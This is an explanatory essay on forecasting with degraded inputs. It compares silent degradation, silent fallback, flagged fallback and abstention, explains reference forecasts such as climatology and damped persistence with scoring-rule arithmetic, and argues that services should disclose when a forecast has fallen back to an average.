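# Falling back to a reference forecast when a predictor's inputs fail, and telling users

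## Reference forecasts and degraded predictors

A reference forecast is a simple forecast that needs few or no live inputs, such as the historical average for the time of year or the last value an instrument measured. Forecasters use it as a baseline to see how much accuracy more elaborate methods add, and they publish it in place of their usual prediction when the predictor becomes unreliable. A predictor is *degraded* when its inputs are missing, stale or wrong, so that its usual accuracy no longer holds. Most of the vocabulary comes from meteorology, but the problem arises wherever a program predicts from data that can fail to arrive, such as in electricity markets or when a language model loses access to a file.

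Suppose a service publishes the chance of rain for one city at six every morning. Its model reads weather radar, among other things. At two o'clock one night the radar feed stops. The program does not crash. It picks up the last images that arrived, which show a clear sky, and computes a 9% chance of rain from them. By six nobody has restored the feed, and the morning bulletin has to go out. The service has four choices:

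- It can publish the 9% as if nothing had happened. This is *silent degradation*. The figure may even turn out well, but it rests on a sky four hours old.
- It can drop the model's figure and print a substitute in the usual place without comment, say 29%, the share of days in the year on which it rains there. This is *silent fallback*.
- It can print the same 29% and add that the radar feed is down and that the figure is the yearly average. This is *flagged fallback*.
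- It can publish no figure at all, not even the average. This is *abstention*.

The choices differ in the number users receive and in what they believe about its source. Silent and flagged fallback give the same number, but silent fallback, like silent degradation, leaves users with the false impression that the model is working as usual. If the service abstains, a farmer who has to decide whether to spray will still assume some chance of rain. Notes on seasonal prediction from the National Weather Service (2012), the US government's forecasting agency, describe the historical distribution as what a user relies on when there is no other information, and add that it is "supposedly known to the user". But many users will not know the 29% that they would have to supply themselves.

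### The basic terms

The 29% comes from a worked example in *Forecast verification*, a web guide by meteorologists on how to assess forecasts. The example uses an invented year of daily rain forecasts for one place, in which it rains on 105 of the 365 days. That share, about 29%, is the *base rate*, which is how often the event happens regardless of the circumstances on a particular day.

*Climatology* is the reference forecast that gives the historical average or distribution for the place and season. For a yes-or-no event like rain, this is the base rate. Climatology for the invented city is a 29% chance of rain every day or, with enough records to separate the months, perhaps 40% in November and 15% in July. For temperature, it might be an average July maximum of 27 °C and the spread of past July values around it.

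*Persistence* is the reference forecast that the latest measured value will continue. If the gauge caught 4 mm yesterday, persistence gives 4 mm for today. Unlike climatology, it needs one live input, the latest reading, so an outage can make it unavailable too. The World Meteorological Organization's Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research lists persistence, climatology and random chance as the usual unskilled references. It defines skill as accuracy relative to one of these references, which the skill score expresses as a single number. The comparison matters because easily predicted weather can make even an unskilled forecaster accurate.

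*Calibration*, which meteorologists usually call reliability, is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Out of 100 days with a 70% forecast, about 70 should be wet. Calibration alone guarantees little, as the guide's invented year shows. Forecasters predicted rain on 120 days, and it rained on 82 of them (68%). They predicted no rain on the other 245 days, and it rained on 23 (9%). A service that published 68% on the first group of days and 9% on the second would have been calibrated over that year, but so would a service that published 29% every day. Only the first service separates wet days from dry ones, a quality the guide calls resolution.

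A *proper scoring rule* is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the probability it believes. The most common example is the Brier score, which the National Weather Service's *Glossary Forecast Verification Metrics* defines as the mean squared error of a probability forecast, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 30% and reports 30% can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Reporting either 10% or 50% gives an expected score of 0.25. Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule. Under the same belief, reporting 30% gives an expected absolute error of 0.42, while reporting 0% gives 0.30, so the forecaster can expect a better score by claiming a certainty it does not have.

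In a 1993 essay that the guide summarizes, the meteorologist Allan Murphy distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. Quality is how well the forecast matches what happened, value is how useful it is for decisions, and consistency is how closely it matches the forecaster's best judgment given what the forecaster knows. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by being consistent.

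The same invented year gives a rough idea of how much losing an input can worsen a forecast. The service that publishes 68% and 9% has a Brier score of 0.13 over the year, while climatology, which gives 29% every day, scores 0.20. Suppose the radar feed failed for the whole year and the model still issued 68% on 120 days and 9% on 245 days, but which days got which figure bore no relation to the weather. Its expected score would be 0.28, clearly worse than if it had fallen back to climatology. Its published figures would still average 29%, and nobody could tell from them alone that anything was wrong.

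That last score assumes a harsher failure than most real outages, which usually leave a model with some information. Old radar images, for example, stay somewhat useful for a while. Whether a degraded predictor is better or worse than climatology therefore depends on the predictor and on which inputs it has lost.

### Failed inputs and hard forecasts

A forecast can be very uncertain even when every input is working. If a slow front may reach the city by noon or stall fifty kilometers to the west, a sound model with all its feeds might compute a 45% chance of rain. The event is hard to predict, and 45% is the right figure to publish. *Forecast verification* treats this kind of uncertainty as a property of the observations. The more they vary, the harder the forecast tends to be.

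An input failure is a problem with the service, and it can happen when the weather is easy to forecast. On the night of the outage, a broad band of rain might be an hour from the city and obvious on any working radar, while the model computes a 9% chance of rain.

The service doesn't need to replace the working model's 45%, because that figure already reflects the uncertainty. But the degraded model computes its probabilities as though the images were current, so its 9% doesn't reflect the loss of the feed unless its designers built it to recognize a gap.

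The difference also matters to readers. Engineers will repair the feed, and another service may never have lost it, so a reader who knows about the outage can wait for the next bulletin or look elsewhere. Looking elsewhere helps much less with the stalled front, since every competent service will be unsure about it at six in the morning. The figure alone will not always show which situation applies, because a model with working inputs can also produce 29% on an uncertain morning. Readers can then distinguish its forecast from the yearly average only by the accompanying words.

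### The "equal chances" label

The US National Weather Service's Climate Prediction Center has published flagged climatology forecasts for decades. They appear in its seasonal temperature and precipitation outlooks, where many maps have large white areas marked EC, for "equal chances".

The outlooks give probabilities for three classes. For each place and season, the Climate Prediction Center sorts a thirty-year record, currently 1991 to 2020. The ten coldest (or driest) years define "below normal", the ten warmest (or wettest) define "above normal", and the ten in between define "near normal". Climatology is therefore one third for each class. Where forecasters have no tools that favor above or below normal, the Center's *How to Read the 3-class Three-Month Outlook maps* sets the chance of each class at 33.33% and gives the region the EC label. The National Weather Service's *Climate Outlooks*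 (2021), the directive that governs these products, prescribes the label for areas "where a favored class cannot be determined".

The National Weather Service's *Climate Outlooks* (2004), an earlier version of the directive, replaced the label "CL", presumably short for climatology, with "EC". The new label at least describes the forecast, so readers don't need to know the technical term for its source.

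Like the rain service, the Center has a deadline. Under the 2021 directive, it releases thirteen outlooks for overlapping three-month seasons together on the third Thursday of each month, at about 8:30 a.m. Eastern time, and does not update or amend them afterwards. The Center can use EC to meet that schedule when it has no basis for favoring one outcome over another.

The rain service, however, publishes its model's figure unless it finds a reason to switch to climatology, while the seasonal forecasters start from one third each for above, near and below normal and change those odds only when they have a reason. They do so by a fixed convention. If they raise the chance of above normal to 40%, they usually leave near normal at 33.3% and take the whole increase from below normal, which drops to 26.7%.

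An equal-chances (EC) forecast is different from a forecast of near-normal conditions, though the two are easy to confuse. When the Center gives near normal a 40% chance, with 30% each for above and below, it predicts that an ordinary season is more likely than usual. With EC, it makes no such prediction. The outlooks of October 15, 2026, issued during a very strong El Niño (a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific), included both. *El Nino looms large over U.S. Winter Outlook* (2026), from the Weather Service's parent agency, NOAA, gave near-normal temperatures as most likely for parts of the Southeast in the coming winter, and equal chances for Hawaii and much of the Southwest. *Using Visualization Science to Improve Expert and Public Understanding* (2019) reports that both professional users and the general public misunderstood some of the probability coloring on the Center's maps.

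NOAA's explainer *Understanding NOAA's monthly and seasonal climate outlooks* gives two reasons for an equal-chances (EC) forecast. Sometimes no strong influence in the climate system favors one outcome, and forecasters default to the historical frequencies. At other times influences compete, and forecasters cannot tell which will dominate. The Climate Prediction Center's *Prognostic Discussion for Long-Lead Seasonal Outlooks* (November 2025) gives both reasons. It describes EC areas as regions "where climate signals are weak" and says that EC covers more area in the outlooks for later seasons because the guidance is weak, conflicting or both. It also put EC over western Oregon and Washington, where past La Niña winters (the cool counterpart of El Niño) pointed to a wet season but the model guidance did not support one.

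Nothing has broken in any of these cases. The clearest evidence is the Southwest in the October 2026 outlook for November to January. The Climate Prediction Center's *Prognostic Discussion for Long-Lead Seasonal Outlooks* (2026) attributes the EC temperature forecast there to the large spread among the forecast tools and among past strong El Niño events. For the same region and season, the Center favored above-normal precipitation. The forecasters had their guidance, which gave a usable signal for precipitation but none for temperature. EC marks the absence of a usable signal, and the Center's definitions of it do not mention missing data.

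The "equal chances" label is also common. In *An Evaluation of the 10 Years of Seasonal Climate Outlooks*, Meyer, Hemauer and colleagues examined 4,368 temperature outlooks and 4,368 precipitation outlooks for the three forecast divisions that cover Wisconsin, from December 1994 to October 2004. Equal chances, the reference forecast, made up 64.5% of the temperature outlooks and 84.3% of the precipitation outlooks. For April-to-June temperatures, the share reached 97%.

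People who know the product well disagree somewhat about whether EC is a forecast at all. *Communicating CPC’s Seasonal Forecasts*, from the University of Arizona climate research program CLIMAS, explains the label by saying that "forecasters don't make predictions if they don't have forecast skill", which would make EC a form of abstention. Meyer and colleagues call an accurate EC outlook an oxymoron, since it amounts to an accurate prediction that precipitation will be random. But EC assigns a definite probability to each class, so unlike a blank map, it can be checked against what happened. When Meyer and colleagues checked, they found that above-normal temperatures often followed an EC outlook in the seasons from late summer through winter, which they read as missed opportunities to predict warmth. The result suggests that a reference forecast can be miscalibrated, for instance when the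 climate has warmed since the years used to calculate the average.

The rain service could copy the fixed schedule, the historical probabilities and the plain label, but not the explanation. A reader who sees EC over Arizona can infer that specialists went through the usual guidance and found no lean, so a much better seasonal forecast probably doesn't exist anywhere. But a reader who sees 29% beside a notice about a dead radar feed should infer that a better forecast exists at some other service, or will exist here once the feed is back. If the service printed "no clear signal today" during the outage, the number would still be defensible, but readers would be misled about where it came from.

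## Whether honesty requires the switch, the notice or both

Honesty during an outage involves two questions. The first is whether the published number reflects the information the service still has, which bears on whether to switch to the reference forecast. The second is whether readers have a false idea of the number's source, which bears on whether to add a notice. A service can publish a sound number and still mislead readers about its source. It can also be truthful about the source but publish an unsound number, as when it leaves the model's 9% in place and adds that its radar images are four hours old.

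### The honest number

Suppose that, given everything the service still has to go on, the chance of rain is p, and the service publishes q. With probability p it rains and the Brier score is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it stays dry and the score is q². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The service cannot change p(1 − p) by publishing a different figure. The term (q − p)² is zero only when q = p, so it penalises publishing anything other than p. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) describes Brier, the score's inventor, as the first to look for a score with this property, one that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

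The value of p depends on the information available. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) proves that the best forecast is the one conditional on the information the forecaster holds. More information improves the forecast unless the smaller set already leads to the same one. When the radar fails, p changes from the chance of rain given the radar images to the chance given whatever information is left. If only the long-run record is left, p is the base rate.

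In the invented year of rain forecasts, a service that can no longer tell the model's 68% days from its 9% days should publish their weighted average, 29%. Losing that information worsens its expected Brier score by 0.077, and no other constant forecast would make the loss smaller.

Some information usually survives the failure. Suppose past records show that when the sky was clear at two in the morning, it rained later that day 22% of the time. Then 22% is the honest report, and its expected score is 0.172, compared with 0.177 for the yearly average of 29% and 0.189 for the model's 9%. Switching to climatology is therefore an improvement here, but reporting 22% would be better still. The outage itself can also be evidence. If storms tend to knock out the radar, rain is more common during outages than in the year as a whole, and 29% is too low.

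Murphy's idea of consistency, the match between a forecast and the forecaster's best judgment, leads to the same advice. Murphy showed by example that consistency directly affects the quality and value of forecasts. Brown, in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, quotes Murphy as calling the neglect of uncertainty "an extreme form of inconsistency". The remark appears in an argument for probability forecasts, but it also applies to a 9% forecast that ignores a four-hour gap in the data.

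Applying the idea to a program takes some interpretation, since a program has no private judgment to compare with its output. A sensible substitute is the information available to the whole service, including the time stamps on its images and what its staff know. If the time stamp shows that the last image is four hours old, 9% is not the service's best judgment, even though the program computed it correctly.

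Consistency is also different from calibration. *Evaluating Probability Forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011) cites DeGroot and Fienberg's observation that well-calibrated forecasts need not be the forecaster's honest probabilities. The calibrated forecast of 29% is honest on the night of the outage, but a service that published it when the radar was working and the model gave 68% would be withholding what it knew.

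A service might want its fallback to err on the safe side. *Forecast verification* accepts that deliberately overforecasting a rare event may be justified when a miss is very costly, as with fog at airports. That can make sense for a yes-or-no warning to users with similar costs. It works badly for a probability that many different people use, because each person can already be cautious in choosing when to act. If protection costs someone 40 and the possible loss is 100, protecting makes sense above a 40% chance. If the service publishes 50% when the probability is 30%, that person will spend 40 to avoid an expected loss of 30. *The impenetrable hedge* (Jolliffe, 2008) calls any such gap between judgment and forecast "hedging". The Brier score penalizes hedging, but some skill scores can reward it.

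### Why a calibrated average still needs a notice

One argument against a notice is that it adds only clutter if the fallback forecast is already calibrated. *Assessment and added value estimation of an ensemble approach* (2015) points out that a climatological forecast drawn from the observations themselves is perfectly calibrated by definition. A reader who takes the figure at face value therefore has no false belief about how often such forecasts come true.

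But the best action can differ even when the forecast number is the same. Suppose a contractor has to decide whether to cover a building site. Covering it costs 20, and rain on an uncovered site does 100 of damage. The forecast is a 30% chance of rain, so leaving the site open has an expected cost of 30. If the 30% comes from the full model and no better forecast is on the way, the contractor should cover the site now.

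Now suppose that the 30% is a fallback, that the radar will be back in an hour, and that waiting an hour costs 2. The restored model will give either 10%, with a chance of 2/3, or 70%, with a chance of 1/3. These average 30%, so the fallback is correct as far as it goes. If the new figure is 10%, the contractor leaves the site open, at an expected cost of 10. If it is 70%, the contractor covers the site for 20. The expected cost of waiting is

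2 + (2/3 × 10) + (1/3 × 20) = 15.3.

Waiting saves 4.7 on average and would be worthwhile at any price below 6.7. A contractor who sees only "30%" in the usual place has no reason to wait, so he pays 20.

The full model's forecasts also change, so waiting for the next one can be worthwhile even without an outage. The value of waiting depends on how far the next forecast is likely to move. Regnier (2014), who studies successive probability forecasts of a single event, gives the example of a forecast for the 2014 US Senate election that put the chance of a Republican majority at 50.4% in July 2013 and 50.8% in March 2014. Anyone who delayed a decision between those dates hoping for a clearer forecast gained almost nothing.

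Rain forecasts improve more steadily. Lai and colleagues scored the National Weather Service's forecasts for Queens, New York, from June 2007 to March 2009. The Brier score was 0.125 one day ahead, 0.021 worse two days ahead and 0.085 worse seven days ahead. In the contractor's example, the expected score improves from 0.21 to 0.13 in the hour it takes to restore the feed, about as much as the Queens forecasts improved over six days. The contractor's figures are invented, so the comparison shows only how large the effect of an outage could be. Still, a reader who expects the next update to bring the usual small change will underestimate the value of waiting.

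The benefit disappears if the restored forecast cannot change the decision. If the model were going to give 25% or 35%, the contractor would cover the site either way, and waiting would only add 2 to the bill. The benefit also disappears if the rain might arrive before the repair.

Even someone who has to decide at once may need to know the forecast's source to combine it with other evidence. Suppose the contractor sees a kind of dark cloud that is four times as common before rain as before dry weather. If the 30% is the yearly average, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of rain by four, from 3 to 7 to 12 to 7, which is a 63% chance. If the 30% comes from a working model, the radar has probably picked up that cloud already, and the figure should hardly move. A contractor who covers the site only when the chance of rain is above 50% would cover it only in the first case.

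The objection holds for readers who must act immediately, know nothing else about the weather and have no other service to consult, because they will do the same with or without a notice. But the service can't tell which readers these are.

### Lying and misleading

Philosophers distinguish lying from misleading, which helps to locate the fault in a silent fallback. By the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to tell another person something one believes to be false, intending that the person believe it. Operators whose service silently falls back to 29% don't lie about the chance of rain, because they have good reason to believe the figure. Silent degradation can be worse, because operators who know that the feed is dead and let the 9% go out so that readers will rely on it are stating a probability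 they don't believe. If nobody has noticed the outage, the 9% is a mistake but not a lie, since the definition depends on what the speaker believes.

A true statement can still deceive. In *Saying, commitment, and the lying–misleading distinction*, Marsili and Löhr discuss a standard example in which a dying mother asks her doctor for news of her son. The doctor saw him in good health the day before but knows that he has since been killed. Telling her "He's fine" would be a lie, while "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" would be true but leave her with the same false belief.

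Silent persistence can take either form. If a weather page shows last night's temperature under the heading "now" after the thermometer has failed, the page is wrong. Replacing the heading with last night's time in small print makes the page accurate, but many readers will still take the temperature for the current reading. Unlike the doctor, the service may not know whether the old value still holds, and readers need to know that.

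Marsili and Löhr also examine a test proposed by the philosopher Emanuel Viebahn. Under this test, a speaker who communicates a falsehood lies only if committed to it, meaning that the speaker could not consistently dismiss a challenge to defend it. Suppose a reader asks whether the 29% came from this morning's radar. A service that printed only the number could reply that it never claimed so, but a service that printed it under "radar forecast, updated 6:00" could not. A heading left over from normal operation can therefore make a page false rather than just misleading, even though the number is the same.

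Marsili and Löhr object that the test is circular, because judging whether a reply is consistent requires already knowing what the speaker was committed to. This problem applies to a figure in its usual place on a web page. The page may never name the source, yet regular readers have learned to expect the model's forecast there.

Covering the site too early costs the contractor the same whether the page's forecast was a lie or only misleading. The account reproduced in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* counts true but misleading statements as deception, and accepts that deception can be inadvertent. On that account, a silent fallback can deceive users even if the engineer who wrote it years ago only wanted to keep the page from going blank. Some AI developers' published honesty norms also cover false impressions that a model creates with true statements.

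A notice without a switch is not enough either. If the service publishes 9% and adds that the radar images are four hours old, it misleads nobody about the source. But readers have to work out how much to adjust the figure, and most lack the records that would lead them to 22%. An expert might find the raw output useful, and the service can offer it, labeled as output from a model run on old data. The service should still publish the number it has most reason to believe as its forecast for the day.

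### Where disclosure ends

Every forecast combines sources. A rain model, for example, may combine radar, satellites and dozens of gauges with historical averages, and on most days at least one gauge will be out of order. If honesty required a notice for each gap, most bulletins would carry one, and readers couldn't tell which outages matter.

Whether readers need a notice may depend partly on how much the failed input contributed to the forecast. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) shows that an additional variable improves a forecast only to the extent that it adds information about the outcome. If one of forty gauges fails and its neighbors record nearly the same rainfall, the forecast barely changes, and readers lose nothing if they aren't told. A service can estimate the effect in advance by rerunning its model on past days without the input and checking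 how often the forecast changes enough to alter a typical user's decision.

How a service should tell readers also depends on what they expect. If its ten-day forecasts always rely heavily on climatology, it can explain this once in its documentation, because that is how the product normally works. When the radar fails, readers no longer get the forecast they have come to rely on, so the service needs to notify them at the time.

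Deciding when to notify users is harder if a system shifts weight toward climatology gradually as inputs drop out. Such a system never switches at a definite moment, so any cutoff for a notice will be somewhat arbitrary. The service also doesn't know all its users' costs, so it cannot calculate exactly when a gap becomes important to them. These difficulties justify not reporting trivial gaps, but the service should still tell users when the whole forecast has become a yearly average.

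### When to publish no figure

When a sound average exists, a flagged fallback serves readers better than a blank and is no less honest. A service that gives no number cannot give a wrong one, but readers who have to act will then assume a number of their own. If that number is r and the chance given the surviving information is p, the expected Brier score is worse by (r − p)². A farmer who guesses 50% after a wet week, when the right figure is 29%, adds 0.044 to the expected score, more than half of what the outage itself added. Readers with better information than the yearly average can ignore the average if the service has flagged it.

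The argument is weaker when no group of past cases fits the one at hand. Lai and colleagues mention oncologists who predict a patient's chance of surviving for a given time without the cancer progressing. Suppose a program makes this prediction from a tumor's genetic profile, and the profile is lost. The records might show a 60% chance for patients of the same age and 30% for patients with the same rare type of tumor. There might be no records for the new drug this patient is taking. Either percentage could be called the base rate, and there would be very little evidence for choosing one over the other.

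Some Bayesians would answer that a forecaster always has a probability. In the statistician Bruno de Finetti's tradition, as Lai and colleagues describe it, a coherent forecaster has a joint probability distribution over everything that could be observed. A doctor in this position who believed and reported 45% would be consistent in Murphy's sense. But calling the 45% a base rate would suggest a record of similar patients that does not exist. The doctor can offer it as a personal judgment, or give the 60% and the 30% with a description of each group. A program with no such judgment behind it can still report the two group figures. If neither group resembles the patient closely enough to be informative, it is more honest for the program to give no prediction and say why.

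Abstention also needs a notice, because readers can take silence for an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a California case, *People v. Meza* (1987), in which a prospective juror stayed silent and did not raise a hand in response to questions. The court took this as a negative answer and found the juror guilty of perjury. Similarly, a flood service that lists only active warnings shows a blank page when the rivers are low. If the page is also blank when the river gauges have failed, readers will conclude that there is no danger.

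## Choosing the reference forecast

A service should choose its reference forecast before anything fails, because nobody will have time to test one during an outage. The forecast must not depend on the inputs that failed. The service must know the forecast's typical error in advance, which it can learn by computing the forecast for past dates and comparing it with what happened. Users must also be able to understand the forecast, or a notice that the service has switched to it will mean little to them.

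The same test on past dates shows how much accuracy users would lose by falling back to the reference. *The Ecological Forecast Limit Revisited* (Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "relative forecast limit" for the point in the future beyond which a forecast is no better than its reference. Users lose no accuracy if the system falls back beyond that point.

Climatology is the safest choice in an outage. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for meteorologists, points out that a forecaster can read an average temperature from a table without knowing the current weather. Persistence can go wrong even when a reading arrives. If a power plant's meter fails and reports zero megawatts, persistence will keep forecasting zero.

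### Persistence, climatology and a blend of the two

Whether the last reading or the average is the better forecast depends mainly on autocorrelation, as *Making reference solar forecasts* (2019) shows for solar power. Autocorrelation (ρ) is the correlation between values of the same series a given interval apart. If ρ is near 1 for a one-day interval, today's value will be close to yesterday's, but if ρ is near 0, yesterday's value doesn't help predict today's.

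Suppose the series is stationary, meaning that its mean μ, its variance σ² and its autocorrelation do not change over time. Climatology always forecasts μ, so its mean squared error is simply σ². Persistence forecasts the last value x, and the outcome is y. Both have variance σ², and their covariance is ρσ², so the mean squared error of persistence is

E[(y − x)²] = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2(1 − ρ)σ².

This is smaller than σ² only when ρ is above 0.5. As ρ falls to zero, the mean squared error of persistence rises to twice that of climatology, and its root-mean-square error rises to √2 times that of climatology. *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) reports the same √2 ratio for persistence at long lead times.

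*Damped persistence* keeps only a fraction a of the last reading's departure from the average, so it forecasts μ + a(x − μ). Its mean squared error is (1 − 2aρ + a²)σ², which is smallest when a = ρ. The best forecast of this kind is therefore ρx + (1 − ρ)μ, a weighted average of persistence and climatology, and its error is (1 − ρ²)σ². Unless ρ is 0 or 1, this error is lower than that of persistence or climatology alone.

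Suppose the average July maximum is 27 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C, and yesterday's maximum was 33 °C. The table gives each forecast for today, with its mean squared error and, in brackets, its root-mean-square error in degrees.

| Reference | Error | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology | σ² | 27 °C; 1.00σ² (4.0 °C) | 27 °C; 1.00σ² (4.0 °C) |
| Persistence | 2(1 − ρ)σ² | 33 °C; 0.80σ² (3.6 °C) | 33 °C; 1.40σ² (4.7 °C) |
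| Damped persistence | (1 − ρ²)σ² | 30.6 °C; 0.64σ² (3.2 °C) | 28.8 °C; 0.91σ² (3.8 °C) |

ρ depends on the time between the last good reading and the time of the forecast, which grows during an outage until someone repairs the feed. If ρ is 0.6 over one day and 0.36 over two, persistence is more accurate than climatology on the first day but less accurate on the second. Damped persistence avoids the need to switch methods because its forecast moves toward the average as ρ falls. Its mean squared error rises from 0.64σ² on the first day to 0.87σ² on the second. It is also easy to explain to users as yesterday's temperature, moved partway back to normal for July.

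Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, set out the errors of climatology, persistence and a blend of the two, and the conditions under which climatology or persistence has the smaller error. He noted that these conditions and the advantage of blending had been in the meteorological literature for about 30 years, with little effect on practice. Solar forecasters have since taken up the idea, and *Verification of deterministic solar forecasts* highly recommends the blend as the standard reference. Voyant, Notton and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting*, add that the blend is robust if a detector suddenly fails while forecasts are going out automatically.

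Climate forecasters have also used damped persistence in regular operation. The seasonal forecasting system in Barnston et al. (2010) needs future sea-surface temperatures. Outside the tropics, it estimates them by taking last month's departure from normal, shrinking it to about 37% over three months, and adding it to the seasonal average. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) describes a related but more elaborate method, Persistence++, which combines two recent observations and a 20-year climatology with the main model's forecast. A service that used Persistence++ as a fallback for that model would have to refit the weights without the model's forecast.

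Real data follow the formulas only roughly. At Ajaccio in Corsica, Voyant and colleagues found that the root-mean-square error of persistence rose from 22% of average solar radiation one hour ahead to 55% seven hours ahead, while that of damped persistence rose only from 21% to 34%. The error of climatology stayed near 71%, far higher than the theory allows, presumably because climatology ignored the time of day and the other two methods adjusted for it. On the Greek island of Tilos, plain persistence was more accurate than damped persistence at 15 minutes ahead, with an error of 14% against 19%. At 150 minutes it was much less accurate, with an error of 117% against 26%.

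Damping can do worse than the average alone. In *Long-Range Distillation* (2025), damped persistence forecasts of land temperature four weeks ahead scored 9.5% worse than climatology on a measure that covered the whole predicted distribution, not only its center. Damping can improve little on the average that far ahead. If ρ is 0.1, the best possible blend removes only 1% of the squared error, and a small mistake in the fitted average or spread can worsen the score by more than that blend improves it.

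### Seasonal repetition and simpler models

Electricity demand varies with the time of day and the day of the week, so the last reading can be a poor forecast even for the next few hours. *Seasonal repetition* uses the value from the same point in the previous cycle as the forecast, such as nine o'clock last Tuesday for nine o'clock this Tuesday. With a weekly cycle, it can keep working through an outage of several days, because the values it repeats arrived before the feed failed.

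Seasonal repetition does not suit every series. In *SpatialEpiBench* (2026), a comparison of epidemic forecasts, it was competitive with persistence on influenza-like illness and slightly better on one dataset for RSV, another respiratory virus. It did worse than persistence on one dataset of deaths and one of case counts.

The right cycle isn't always obvious either. *How Seasonal Reference Choice Changes the Apparent Gains of Chronos Models* (ChandraMohan, 2026) compares several rules on eight series of hourly electricity use. One rule repeated yesterday's values and another repeated last week's. A third used last week's values for Saturday, Sunday and Monday and yesterday's for other days, and a fourth mixed the daily and weekly values. For each test, ChandraMohan picked the rule with the lowest error over 42 days and scored it on a later 42 days. For forecasts up to a week ahead, the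 chosen rule beat repeating last week's values in 21 of 30 cases, tied in four and lost in five. In one zone of the Moroccan city of Tetouan it cut the average error from 921 to 607, but in another it raised the error from 814 to 866. Six weeks of data is evidently too little to choose reliably, and a service with no more than that might do better to repeat last week's values.

An older or simpler model can preserve information that is lost in an average. In river forecasting, for example, much of the water that will pass a gauge this week is already in the catchment. In *Selecting reference streamflow forecasts*, Bennett, Robertson and colleagues (2013) tested reference forecasts for two Australian rivers up to nine days ahead. The best ran the usual river model but replaced the rainfall forecast with 100 nine-day sequences of rain recorded at the same time of year in the past. Persistence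 kept some skill for three days on the Cotter River and for less than one day on the South Esk.

That result depended on correcting the model with recent river readings. Without that correction, persistence beat the model on the Cotter for forecasts up to a day ahead, even when the model used the rain that actually fell. A service that loses its river gauges as well as its rainfall forecast can't count on the same performance.

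In *How do I know if my forecasts are better?*, Pappenberger, Ramos and colleagues (2015) tested 23 reference forecasts on Europe's flood-warning system to find the hardest one to beat, which is also the most accurate substitute if its inputs are still available. Long-term averages of river flow were very easy to beat. The hardest to beat overall came from running the river model on the latest observed rain and temperature. However, the main comparison favors references that use the river model, because it scored all the references against flows that the same model had calculated from observed weather, not against gauge readings.

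A simple reference forecast can sometimes beat a sophisticated predictor whose inputs are all intact. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 language models on forecasting events in simulated worlds. In an epidemic simulation without vaccination, only seven beat a textbook model that tracks how many people are susceptible, infectious and recovered. On questions whose true probability lay between 5% and 95%, none beat the base rate in a strategy game, although 17 beat it in a city simulation. The language models mostly ran at their lowest reasoning settings, and the base rates came from thousands of replays of similar worlds, a record that few real services have.

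A simpler model helps only if it can run without the failed input. For example, a river model that needs current rainfall can't replace the main model when the rain gauges are down. Some services instead train the main model to work with missing inputs.

### How a reference goes wrong

All the error formulas above assume that the average is right. If it is off by b, the squared error of climatology becomes σ² + b². Damped persistence has a smaller bias, (1 − ρ)b, because part of its forecast comes from a recent reading.

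A trend gradually makes a historical average less accurate as a forecast. Suppose a place warms by 0.04 °C a year. An average over 1991 to 2020 describes the climate of about 2005, so in 2026 it is roughly 0.8 °C too low. This bias adds 4% to the squared error for daily temperatures with a standard deviation of 4 °C, but 64% for a seasonal average with a standard deviation of 1 °C. A shorter, more recent averaging period reduces the bias, but using fewer years makes the average less certain.

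Conditions can also change abruptly. Bennett and colleagues calculated average river flows from records up to the end of 2009, which included most of Australia's Millennium Drought. The South Esk record began in 2001, so its average covered only drought years. The test period was wetter than normal, and climatology consistently forecast too little water. The resampled rainfall came from the same dry years and was also biased low, but it gave the best results of the substitutes.

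An average may also cover the wrong group of cases. *WeatherBench* (2020), a standard test set for weather models, includes two climatologies. For temperatures about a kilometer and a half above the ground, a single average over all dates had a root-mean-square error of 5.5 °C, while separate averages for each calendar week had an error of 3.5 °C. For the same reason, the rain service should prefer monthly frequencies to the yearly 29%.

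### When the rains are late

Sometimes the right group changes from day to day. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) studies forecasts of when the monsoon rains begin in different parts of India. Farmers who plant after an early burst of rain can lose the crop if a dry spell follows, so the study defines onset as the start of the first substantial five-day wet spell that is not followed by a ten-day dry spell within 30 days. It counts only dates after the monsoon has reached Kerala, in the far south.

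The usual climatology for the onset of the rains is a fixed distribution of past onset dates. For an area around 18°N, it gives a 9% chance of onset in the week after June 26. If the rains have not started by then, that figure is badly wrong, because the distribution still puts most of the probability on earlier dates, even though farmers can see that onset has not happened.

Aitken and colleagues replace it with an "evolving-expectations" model. They smooth 124 years of onset dates into a probability curve for each area. On each forecast date without an onset, they remove the part of the curve that has passed and rescale the rest to add up to one:

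P(onset next week, given none yet) = P(onset next week) / P(no onset yet).

Conditioning on no onset by June 26 raises the chance of onset in the following week from 9% to 42%. The fixed climatology therefore put the chance of no onset by that date at only about 0.09 / 0.42, or 21%. If 42% is right, publishing 9% adds (0.42 − 0.09)² = 0.11 to the expected Brier score, which is more than the rain service lost when its radar failed.

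The updated model beat the fixed climatology at every weekly lead time up to four weeks, both in 2000–2024 and in 1965–1978. It also beat the raw probabilities from NGCM, a Google weather model that combines physics with machine learning. At longer lead times, it beat NGCM on some measures even after the researchers corrected NGCM's overconfidence. A forecast could therefore beat the fixed climatology and still be worse than what farmers could infer from the date and from seeing that their fields are still dry.

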